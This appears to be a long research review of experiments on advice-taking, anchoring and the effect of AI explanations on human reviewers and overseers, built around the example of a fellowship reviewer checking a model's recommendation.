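Yaniv's account predicts that people will give advice more weight if they learn the advisor's reasons. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), several experiments support this prediction, because people discounted advice less when they could exchange arguments with the advisor. But an argument can also contain new evidence about the answer, so it could persuade people even if Yaniv were wrong about why they discount advice given without reasons.

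In a cleaner test, Soll and Mannes (2011, *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*) took away participants' own reasons by removing the cues on which they had based their estimates. Participants discounted advice as much as before. They also overrated their ability relative to their advisors', but this didn't account for all of the discounting. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither explanation was adequate.

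Trouche and colleagues went further by switching the participant's answer with the advice, as the choice-blindness researchers had switched photographs. They asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. For one country, the screen later showed an arbitrary number as the participant's own answer and presented their real answer as advice from someone else. If people go by the reasons behind their original answer, they should prefer this "advice" and give it a weight above 0.5. The 76 people who didn't report noticing the switch gave it an average weight of 0.39. They gave genuine advice only 0.23, so their real answer still had some influence, but they favoured the number they believed was theirs.

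Familiarity may explain part of that influence, since participants had entered the "advice" themselves a few minutes earlier. In a second experiment, both numbers were familiar, because the one falsely presented as the participants' own was a number they had given for a different country, and the weight on the "advice" dropped to 0.26.

People's original reasons can't fully explain these results, but a selective search for reasons to defend their supposed answers could. Trouche and colleagues therefore asked another group to answer as quickly as possible. These participants favoured their supposed answers just as much, and those who took longer were no more biased than the rest. The researchers conclude that people are by default wary of what others tell them, because others' interests may differ from their own, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this wariness.

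That may be right, but the hurried group still had time to think of a reason. They took 5.4 seconds per answer, compared with 6.3 seconds for people under no pressure. Most people also have little basis for estimating life expectancy in Brazil. The experiments show that when people have few reasons on either side, they favour an answer just because they believe it is their own. A reviewer who has spent half an hour on an application has many more reasons, and those may matter more to her than whether the judgment is her own.

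Nearly all of these accounts predict that people who are surer of their first answer will take less advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found this with AI advice, though in an exploratory analysis of only 27 people.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier value or answer on a later judgment. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, recounts the best-known demonstration. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of numbers to stop at 10 or 65, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen 10 guessed 25% and people who had seen 65 guessed 45%, though the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

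Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible value. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop too soon. If so, paying people to be accurate should make them adjust further. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* notes that it often doesn't when the researcher supplies the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in only one direction, as they would if they moved from the anchor towards the nearest plausible value.

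A different account, selective accessibility, holds that people who consider an anchor mainly think of facts consistent with it. A reviewer who has just read "accept" would then notice an applicant's strengths more readily than his weaknesses. The model's answer would affect which reasons come to mind, including the objections she could raise, as well as giving her the starting point that the adjustment account describes.

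### Whether following AI advice is a bias

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied anchoring to an AI model's predictions. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class from ten facts such as absences and past failures. During 15 practice cases, participants learned that the model was 85% accurate, which was true of those cases. In the 36 test cases, its predictions were right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25. The researchers took this as evidence that people anchor on the model's prediction and need time to move away from it.

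A second experiment with 479 people included a group who worked without the model. On cases where the model was wrong and had low confidence, this group was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who had the same 25 seconds but also saw the model's prediction. But over all the cases, every group was right about 61% or 62% of the time, because the model helped people when it was correct.

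Collins objects that this is not a bias. The researchers had told participants that the model was 85% accurate, and practice cases had confirmed it, so participants had good reason to follow the model. They could have avoided its mistakes only by ignoring it when it was wrong, and they didn't know when that was.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that the model is right 85% of the time, that a participant alone is right 62% of the time, and that their errors are independent. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree one of them must be right. The probability that it is the model is

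(0.85 × 0.38) / [(0.85 × 0.38) + (0.15 × 0.62)] ≈ 0.78

A participant who believed the accuracy figure she was given should therefore usually have deferred to the model. That figure was misleading, because at the model's real accuracy in the second experiment, about 60%, the same formula gives 0.48, close to a coin toss. Even if the stated figure had been correct, it wouldn't have justified deferring every time. If she were 90% sure of her own answer in a particular case, the probability that the model was right would be only 0.39, and she should overrule it.

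Collins is right that people's poor results on the model's mistakes don't show a bias. The effect of time doesn't show one either, because extra seconds also let people find evidence of their own, and they should disagree more when they have found some. But he hasn't shown that anchoring was absent. If seeing the prediction changed how people read the student's record, they counted the model's opinion twice, once as advice and again as part of what felt like their own impression. Researchers can't use rates of agreement to distinguish this double counting from sensible deference.

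The same ambiguity affects *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which experts making pathology estimates gave AI advice an average weight of 0.51. The paper calls this moderate anchoring, but researchers who study advice would call it almost ideal for an advisor as good as the expert. Experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not it was better than their own, as one would expect if they couldn't tell which was better. They moved further towards it under time pressure.

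Collins thinks the usual problem is too little anchoring, because people often depart from algorithms that are more accurate than they are. That is a fair complaint about many everyday decisions, but an overseer is there partly to find out whether the model is as reliable as its developer believes. If she accepts its answers because someone told her it was 85% accurate, she may be reasonable, but her agreement adds no evidence that the figure is correct.

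Changing the order in which people see an application and a model's recommendation avoids some of this ambiguity. The model is equally reliable in either order, so someone who weighs both sensibly should generally reach the same verdict whichever she sees first.

### Pushing away from advice that comes first

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, report five studies comparing people who saw advice before forming a view with people who judged first and then revised. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph and could win a small bonus for coming within three years. Half saw the advice before the photograph. The others guessed, saw the advice and could then change their answer. Both groups thought the advice came from another participant, but it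 was the median guess of a separate group, and so a sensible estimate.

The people who saw the advice first gave fewer final answers close to it, which Rader and colleagues call the push-away effect. For example, if the advice is 40, someone who has already guessed 39 will probably take it as confirmation and answer 40 or stay at 39. Someone who starts from 40 looks at the face for reasons to go higher or lower, and may end up at 36 or 44.

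Confidence in the advice helps explain the difference. A person who has already guessed can compare the advice with her own answer, and median advice will often be close to it. If the advice is far from her guess, she tends to distrust it and keep her guess. A person who sees the advice first has nothing to compare it with. Participants who saw it first had less confidence in it and were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for additional cues. The push-away effect even appeared in classic anchoring tasks when the anchor was a median answer.

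Another of the studies, with 1,232 participants, tested accuracy with both good and bad advice. The bad advice could be 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw advice first were less accurate with either kind, because they stayed too close to bad advice and moved away from good advice. This makes sense if they adjusted from the advice each time, since someone who starts at 60 needs to move a long way and someone who starts at 40 shouldn't move. Both orders still produced better answers than no advice.

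*First Impressions* (2026) seems to find the opposite. In that study, AI summaries of user reviews influenced people more when they came before the reviews, and people who saw the summary afterwards often didn't revise their opinion. But the studies measure different things. Someone who starts from an AI's rating and moves slightly away from it has been strongly influenced by it but still disagrees with it.

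### Objections that depend on the order

Some of a reviewer's disagreement with a model may therefore exist only because she saw its answer first. Suppose the fellowship's model gives an applicant 70 out of 100. A reviewer who had already scored him at 68 would probably see this as agreement and write nothing. If she saw the 70 first, she might look for something to adjust for and settle on 62. She would then have to explain on the form why her score was eight points lower, and she might answer that the software project has four authors.

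If she noticed the four names while looking for a reason to adjust, and they led her to lower her score, this is formation, even though the order prompted her search. If 70 struck her as too high, and she found the four names only when she had to give a reason on the form, it is rationalization. Rader and colleagues' results are consistent with both, because people who saw advice first looked for more cues but also trusted the advice less. Their age-guessing studies also used numbers, which people can adjust slightly. A reviewer can't slightly adjust a plain "accept", so she might express her doubt as a condition or a critical comment instead.

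The fellowship could measure the effect by showing a random half of its reviewers the model's score before they give their own. If 45% of that half ended up at least five points away from the model, compared with 30% of those who scored first, the order would account for 15 percentage points. That would be a third of the disagreements in the group that saw the model's score first, though the fellowship couldn't tell which third.

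### Judging before reading the model's answer

The simplest remedy, which Rader and colleagues recommend, is to form a view before getting advice. Writing that view down helps an overseer. The fellowship can then check whether its reviewer had noticed the four authors before she read the model's reasons. If her first verdict matches the model's, the agreement is also better evidence that the model is right, because she reached hers without seeing its answer.

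People who already have an opinion use advice less well. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group made their own estimates and then saw five other people's. The other group saw six people's estimates but not the name of the food, so they couldn't form an opinion of their own. The group that didn't know the food had an average error of 66.0 calories, compared with 76.2 for the group that did, though they were less confident. In a second study, people who knew the food did just as badly when nobody asked them for a first estimate, so being able to form an opinion seems to be enough to make people use advice less well.

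Overseers still have reason to form their own opinions. The students who couldn't see the food's name did well because they had six estimates from people who could, and they would have done better still by averaging all six. A reviewer who hasn't read the application can only pass on the model's recommendation, so she won't catch its mistakes. If she judges the application first, she will probably give the model too little weight when it is right, but she will be better able to notice when it is wrong.

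Judging first has another drawback if the reviewer then discusses the case with the model. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought a decision through are more likely to reveal their conclusion when they ask for advice, which can sway the advisor. She should therefore record her verdict where the model can't see it.

Many overseers can't judge before seeing the model's work, as the fellowship reviewer can. Someone rating a chatbot's essay, for example, has to read it first. She could still write down what a good essay should contain before she reads it, or rate the essay before opening the reasoning text. If she reads everything first, her agreement or disagreement may be partly due to the model's influence or the push-away effect. Asking for her reasons afterwards won't show what she would have thought on her own.

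## What changes when the model shows its reasons

Most advice experiments give people only an answer, but an overseer usually gets a recommendation and an argument for it. If Yaniv is right, people would follow a model more when it shows its reasons. That would improve their decisions only if the extra agreement was mostly with correct recommendations. Several researchers have tested this by giving some people a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with reasons.

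### A hiring task with a fact hidden from the AI

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which represented what a manager learns by meeting a candidate. The researchers told participants that the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never saw this score.

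A logistic formula determined which candidates were the right ones to hire. Its coefficients were 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for personality, so an extra point on each multiplied the odds of being hired by about 2.7, 3.3 and 4.5, respectively. Participants didn't know the formula and had to work out what mattered from ten past hiring decisions. The researchers chose the coefficients so that the AI would do better than people who lacked the personality score and worse than people who had it.

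For each of 40 candidates, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw one argument for the recommendation, and a third group saw three. A typical argument was that the company had turned down someone with the same experience and a better education.

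| | No reasoning | One argument | Three arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy in the second half, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Once they had the personality score, all three groups agreed with the AI less and made more correct decisions. But both changes were smaller among people who saw the AI's reasoning. Seeing three arguments had about the same effect as seeing one.

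The effect is small. Over the 20 candidates in the second half, showing reasoning led to less than one extra agreement per person, and the smaller gain in accuracy meant about half a correct decision fewer. People who saw reasoning still improved more than 80% as much as those who didn't. For someone who relies on overseers' objections, though, the number of disagreements matters more, and showing reasons cut these by almost a fifth, from 22.7% of decisions to about 18.5%.

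The design rules out some explanations. If participants deferred to the AI, it wasn't because they thought it had taken personality into account. They had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so its answer couldn't have anchored their first reading of the candidate. The group shown no reasoning waited as long for the recommendation as the group shown one argument, so a longer wait doesn't explain the difference between them.

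The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the agreement figures that seeing the AI's reasoning keeps people from using what they know. The accuracy figures compare the second half with the first, and Chen and colleagues note that reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good policy. A group that starts higher has less to gain, even if it uses the new information equally well. Reasoning raised agreement with the AI by about four points when participants knew something important that the AI didn't, and by only one or two points when they had no such knowledge. Part of that difference may arise because agreement was already near 90% in the first half and had little room to rise.

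The reasoning was also tidier than what a model writes while working on a problem. The researchers had a language model turn Gemini's long reasoning into arguments for its final decision, phrased as if it were still working through the problem. This would mostly have removed doubts and abandoned ideas, which might have made readers more cautious. Commercial chatbots often show condensed reasoning too, so the experiment is realistic in that respect, but it didn't test how people would react to the unedited text.

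### Screening real proposals

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for ventures that address social problems. In 3,002 decisions, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a model's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. Both kinds of help led to better decisions than working alone, but the rationales didn't improve decisions any further. Some evidence suggested that the rationales also led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

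The rationales mattered most where evaluators had to use their own judgment. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier working paper on the same experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues separate the screening form's objective criteria from its subjective ones. When the model failed a proposal on objective criteria, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the model's recommendation. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. This was true of both the 72 experts and the 156 volunteers from the wider community. The fellowship's question about whether an applicant can do independent research is closer to a subjective criterion.

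Some evaluators did use the rationales to find fault with the model. Those who clicked around more when the model failed a proposal on objective criteria were more likely to overrule the model, particularly if they had a rationale to examine. The rationale may have given them something to check. People who already doubted the recommendation may also have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to reject it.

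Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the study that looks more closely at the model's mistakes. Evaluators who read rationales were less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. They were especially likely to follow its advice to reject proposals, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. In the 2025 version, recommendations improved decisions with or without rationales, but in the newer one only recommendations without rationales did. Neither version showed a benefit from adding the rationale.

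The size of the extra deference is uncertain. A company blog post about the newer version, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, puts agreement with the model at roughly 75% with or without rationales, compared with 54% for evaluators working alone. If those figures are right, the rationales hardly changed how often people agreed with the model and mainly changed which recommendations they accepted. "Wrong" here means that the model disagreed with the panel, since nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded.

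### Persuasive wording and checkable reasons

People don't necessarily agree with a model more often when its explanation is written to be more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Only the neutral explanations led people to follow the model significantly more often than the prediction alone did. The extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

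None of the explanations made people noticeably more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. People were better at telling when to follow the model when they saw only its prediction. About 30% of participants did better than the model when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

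Explanations were much more useful in one part of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model's answers were right 60% of the time. When it was right, people who saw only its answer agreed 62.5% of the time, and those who also read its explanation agreed 89.2% of the time. When it was wrong, explanations raised the share of people who still got the question right from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy with explanations was therefore

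(0.60 × 89.2%) + (0.40 × 47.5%) ≈ 72.5%

compared with 48.5% for people who saw the answer alone. Readers of the explanations beat the model, although they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

The difference probably lies in how easily people can check the reasons. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question. An evaluator at MIT Solve can't look up whether a health venture is promising, so a plausible rationale is harder to refute, and many people seem to take its plausibility as a sign that the recommendation is right.

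But people can overlook errors even in reasons that are easy to check. In Sun, Wei and colleagues' *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), 68 people read a model's answers to factual questions along with its reasoning, to which the researchers had sometimes added a mistake. One flawed version placed Miami in California before correctly concluding that the city isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. A closing sentence about the model's confidence mattered at least as much. People accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt. Because everyone saw some reasoning, the study can't show whether people would have done better with the answers alone.

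Accepting the answer about Miami despite the bad reasoning was correct. An overseer who finds a mistake in the reasoning still has to decide whether the conclusion depends on it. Several of Sun's participants said that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary even when the answer seemed right.

A model's reasons can also help people use what they know. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports an experiment in which explanations complemented participants' private information and improved their decisions, although participants undervalued the explanations. An explanation can show what a model took into account, and so what a person could add. Chen and colleagues had already told their participants what the AI lacked, so there was less to learn from its reasoning. The fellowship's reviewer might learn only from the model's reasons that it hadn't considered who wrote the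 software, so reading them could do more good for her than it did in the hiring experiment.

### Moral advice with and without an argument

In some cases the argument adds nothing to the advice's influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice that ChatGPT had written for or against pushing him. The researchers gave some participants the advice without its supporting argument, and told some that it came from "a moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT.

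When ChatGPT's advice included an argument, 70% of participants said that pushing the stranger was right after advice to do so, and 27% after advice against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, and the differences between the two versions were small enough to be due to chance. The results were similar for the supposed moral advisor. Yet participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29).

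The arguments therefore made the advice seem better without making people more likely to follow it. If someone who followed the advice had cited the argument as her reason, she would probably have been rationalizing, because people gave much the same verdicts without the argument. Participants weren't asked for their reasons, so the study doesn't show how many would have rationalized in this way.

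Krügel and colleagues do think participants rationalized, but on different evidence. People who followed the advice rated it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT than from a moral advisor, although the wording was the same. They also considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. The researchers suggest that people followed the advice first and then exaggerated its plausibility to make up for its source. That may be so, but the argument might also have impressed people more because they expected less from a chatbot. The finding that advice without an argument worked as well as advice with one is less ambiguous.

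Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that people conformed more to a supposed AI's moral judgments when it gave reasons. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas after hearing the answers of what they believed was an AI but was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the voice gave answers that went against common moral norms. Adding a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to harm minimization, raised conformity by 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large difference. The justified answers had about as much influence as six actors who posed as fellow participants and all gave the same answer.

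The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results conflict. Krügel's participants read one piece of advice about one dilemma, while Venerina's heard a voice give a series of questionable answers. Some of those who heard no justifications dismissed the AI as poorly trained, and hearing justifications may have made others less likely to do so.

In Venerina's interviews, one participant who had heard the justifications said that the AI "elucidated it, made it clearer", and still felt that the decision was entirely their own. People in that group gave almost the same answers in private writing as they did aloud, whereas those who had faced the actors often went back to their own view on paper. The people who heard the justifications therefore seem to have been sincerely persuaded. But the researchers had chosen the AI's answers because most people would reject them, so someone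 can feel that an argument has made things clearer even when it has led them to a verdict they would normally think wrong.

### Objecting to a step that did no work

An overseer who examines a model's reasoning closely can tell whether a sentence is true, but she may not be able to tell whether it affected anything the model wrote after it.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning a later one depended on. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for grade-school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence with randomness switched off. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the original had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones,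 and asked which of the four it depended on. As a hint, they also showed how the later sentence would have begun without the correct earlier one.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. Participants were right 37.8% of the time with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% of the time with Qwen-3's.

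One of the questions shows what misled them. In it, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence in the model's reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started planning what to calculate instead. Another earlier sentence looks like the source because it restated the problem, including the length of the sprints. Deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the question.

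The study doesn't show how often people's objections miss the point. It measured whether one sentence affected another, and a sentence can do that without affecting the final answer. The problems were also so easy for both models that they may hardly have needed the reasoning. And if a model states an important fact twice, deleting one sentence at a time may change nothing, even though the model relies on the fact.

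Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people can find the step that matters just by reading a model's reasoning carefully. The fellowship's staff could test whether the software project affected the model's recommendation by removing the project from the file and running the model again. They would learn more from that than from rereading the text.

### How reasons affect what gets objected to

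Suppose the reviewer once met the applicant at a workshop, where he couldn't explain how his own software worked. The model has no record of this. After reading its three reasons for accepting him, she may decide that she is making too much of one conversation and approve the application. Because she raises no objection, the fellowship never learns the most useful thing she knew. The lost disagreements in the hiring experiment suggest that this sometimes happens. The private information in that experiment was a clearly labelled score on the screen, which is probably harder to dismiss than a half-remembered conversation.

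If the reviewer does object, the model's reasons may determine what she objects to. Some findings make this plausible, but researchers don't seem to have compared the objections people write when they see the same recommendation with different reasons.

The content of an explanation can influence when people overrule a model. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and could overrule an AI's guess about whether each person was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it when the explanation highlighted gendered words such as "he" or "she", but explanations did not make their decisions better or fairer. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers also overruled an AI more often when its explanations showed that it penalized women or non-White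 borrowers.

A model's reasons can also influence how people later explain a subject in their own words. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Three of the four groups had help from an AI whose classifications were always correct, but for one of these groups, the AI's explanations described features of the wrong style. Afterwards, everyone had to describe the three styles without help. People who had read the wrong explanations scored 54.6% for accuracy, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the classifications, even though they could have opened accurate descriptions of the styles with one click while working with the AI. Describing a style resembles objecting to a recommendation in that people put reasons into words after reading the AI's, but the two tasks are not the same.

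The model's claim about the software project could affect the reviewer in a similar way. She might write about the project's four authors because the claim is in front of her and the file shows it is weak, and leave out the workshop, which she can't prove. Her objection would be sound, but she would have based her verdict on the workshop. If the model had praised the research proposal instead, she might have found a flaw in that. Or the claim could have given her a new doubt that changed her mind, which would be formation.

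To distinguish these cases, the fellowship could ask reviewers to list their doubts, then show them all the same recommendation but randomly vary the reasons given for it. If 60% of objections concerned the software project when the reasons mentioned it and 20% did when they didn't, mentioning the project would have raised that share by 40 percentage points. The earlier lists would show which reviewers already doubted the project and which had listed a different doubt but left it out of their objection.

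## Why people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own

In the hiring experiment, a model's reasons led some people to give up correct doubts. But there is also a good case that arguing with a model's reasons improves an overseer's judgment, because people often judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, and the overseer didn't come up with the model's reasons.

### The argumentative theory

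Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning evolved mainly for use in arguments, where people try to persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. Psychologists have mostly assumed that reasoning exists to help individuals reach better conclusions, but Mercier and Sperber point out that it often does this badly. When people reason about something they already believe intuitively, they tend to look for support and miss their mistakes.

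Their explanation starts from the wariness towards other people's claims that came up in the life-expectancy experiments. Listeners consider how trustworthy a speaker is and whether the message fits what they already know, so they sometimes reject true information. A speaker can overcome this caution by arguing from premises the listener accepts and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent with them. The listener can then judge the argument without trusting the speaker as much.

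If this is right, people should reason differently as speakers than as listeners. A speaker wants to persuade, so she looks for reasons that support her side. She can start with a weak one because the listener will point out its flaws. A listener needs to avoid being misled without missing anything useful, so he has to tell good arguments from bad ones.

The fellowship's reviewer is a listener when she reads the model's three reasons for accepting an applicant and a speaker when she writes her objection. The theory therefore predicts that she will examine the model's claim about the software project with some care and her own reply with much less.

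Mercier and Sperber also predict that people who expect to have to defend a decision will favour one that is easy to justify, which may not be the best one. A reviewer who knows the form will ask for an objection might reject an applicant with an obvious flaw, such as unclear authorship, more readily than one with a serious flaw that is hard to describe.

### People who reject their own arguments

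To compare the two standards fairly, researchers need people to judge the same argument twice, once as its author and once as its audience. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this by adapting the choice-blindness trick. They gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with one premise left unstated. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and explained their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and what appeared to be another participant's answer and explanation. They could then change their minds.

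On the fourth problem, the researchers switched the two answers. Participants who had answered incorrectly saw the correct answer labelled as their own, and their real answer and explanation labelled as someone else's. Participants who had answered correctly saw the most common wrong answer labelled as their own.

Among people who didn't report noticing the switch, 56% rejected the explanation they had written a few minutes earlier and kept an answer that wasn't originally theirs. They rejected 66% of their own arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones. More of them had the right answer at the end than at the start.

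A second experiment, with 174 people, looked more closely at what happens when people produce arguments. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer, before going through the same switch. Few changed their answer to the problem that the researchers later switched, and they abandoned valid answers about as often (13%) as invalid ones (17%).

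| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| *Among those who hadn't noticed:* | | |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% | 43% |
| Had the valid answer before the switch | 41% | 43% |
| Had the valid answer at the end | 62% | 64% |

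Trouche and colleagues conclude that people who wrote arguments were mostly justifying their intuitions after the fact. Some may instead have been putting into words a consideration that their quick answer already rested on. Either way, writing arguments didn't help them find their mistakes. The second experiment also makes practice an unlikely explanation for the later improvement, because participants did no better when they saw the problems a second time to write their arguments.

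The 56% and 58% figures are weaker evidence of careful evaluation than they seem. In the life-expectancy experiments, people favoured a number just because they believed it was their own, and the same preference could make them keep a falsely attributed answer without examining the argument against it. That preference wouldn't explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, so that difference is better evidence. But people who had answered incorrectly were shown the correct answer as their own. Some may have recognised that it was right without finding anything wrong with the explanation for the other answer, whereas an overseer doesn't usually have the right answer in front of her.

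The researchers also excluded about half of the participants, who said they had noticed the switch. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered the switched problem correctly said they noticed, compared with 41% of the others, so the people who remained were worse than average at the problem. Many of the excluded participants may have been fooled too, because only 32% of those who claimed to have noticed could say which problem had changed.

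Logic problems also have provably right answers. A participant who reads a bad argument closely enough can show that its conclusion doesn't follow, but close reading can't prove whether an applicant can do independent research.

The switch made participants think both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with it. Trouche and colleagues think disagreement is the more general cause of the stricter judgment. They cite earlier research in which people were also lenient with others' arguments if they accepted the conclusion. An overseer who is inclined to agree with a model may therefore read its reasons as uncritically as her own.

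### Looking for reasons against an answer one accepts

One remedy is to have the overseer look for reasons against the answer she is about to accept. Psychologists call this considering the opposite.

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether writing down reasons reduces overconfidence. They asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants picked an answer and stated the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. For a second set of questions, they first had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

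On the ordinary questions, the 68 people in the analysis were right 62.9% of the time and 72.0% confident on average, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. When they listed reasons, they were right 66.9% of the time and 69.7% confident, so their overconfidence fell to 2.8 points. That drop was statistically significant, but the rise in correct answers could have been due to chance.

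A second experiment tested which reasons caused the difference. Its 200 participants chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons and then stated their confidence.

| Reasons they had to write | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One contradicting it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

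Only the people who wrote a contradicting reason improved significantly, and only on a stricter measure that compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. A supporting reason probably made no difference because people already think of one when they choose an answer. Those who wrote one of each often used the contradicting reason only to qualify the supporting one. People also found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, though including them didn't change the result.

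The contrary reasons people wrote seem to have had little influence on how sure they were of a particular answer. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of a person's main reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the main reason for the other answer (0.00). This is partly because of how Koriat and colleagues sorted the reasons. A strong enough reason for the other answer would have led the person to choose that answer, and the reason would then have counted as supporting. But Koriat and colleagues also suggest that having to find contrary reasons made people less confident in general, while people still relied on supporting reasons to decide which answers they were surest of. If the same is true of overseers, requiring them to write an objection could make their confidence more realistic even if the objection doesn't affect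 their verdict.

Considering the opposite can also weaken anchoring. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reports a field experiment in which a researcher took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 experienced mechanics and dealers. He suggested a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks to each expert, then asked what they thought the car was worth. He asked half of them to say what argued against his price before giving their own. Among the experts who weren't asked this, those who heard the higher price valued the car at 3,563 marks on average, and those who heard the lower one valued it at 2,520, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among those who were asked, the gap was only 347 marks.

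The selective-accessibility account of anchoring predicts this, since the question makes people think of facts that the anchor had kept out of mind. But the researcher introduced the question by saying that a friend had thought the price too high, or too low, so the half of the experts who were asked it also heard a second opinion that pointed away from the anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues found that experts who thought of more arguments against the high price gave lower estimates, which suggests that the arguments themselves mattered, but the correlation was modest and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

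They also cite two earlier experiments from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) as evidence that the method works beyond numerical estimates. In those experiments, the method reduced bias in how people judged new evidence on social issues and in how they tested their impressions of someone's personality.

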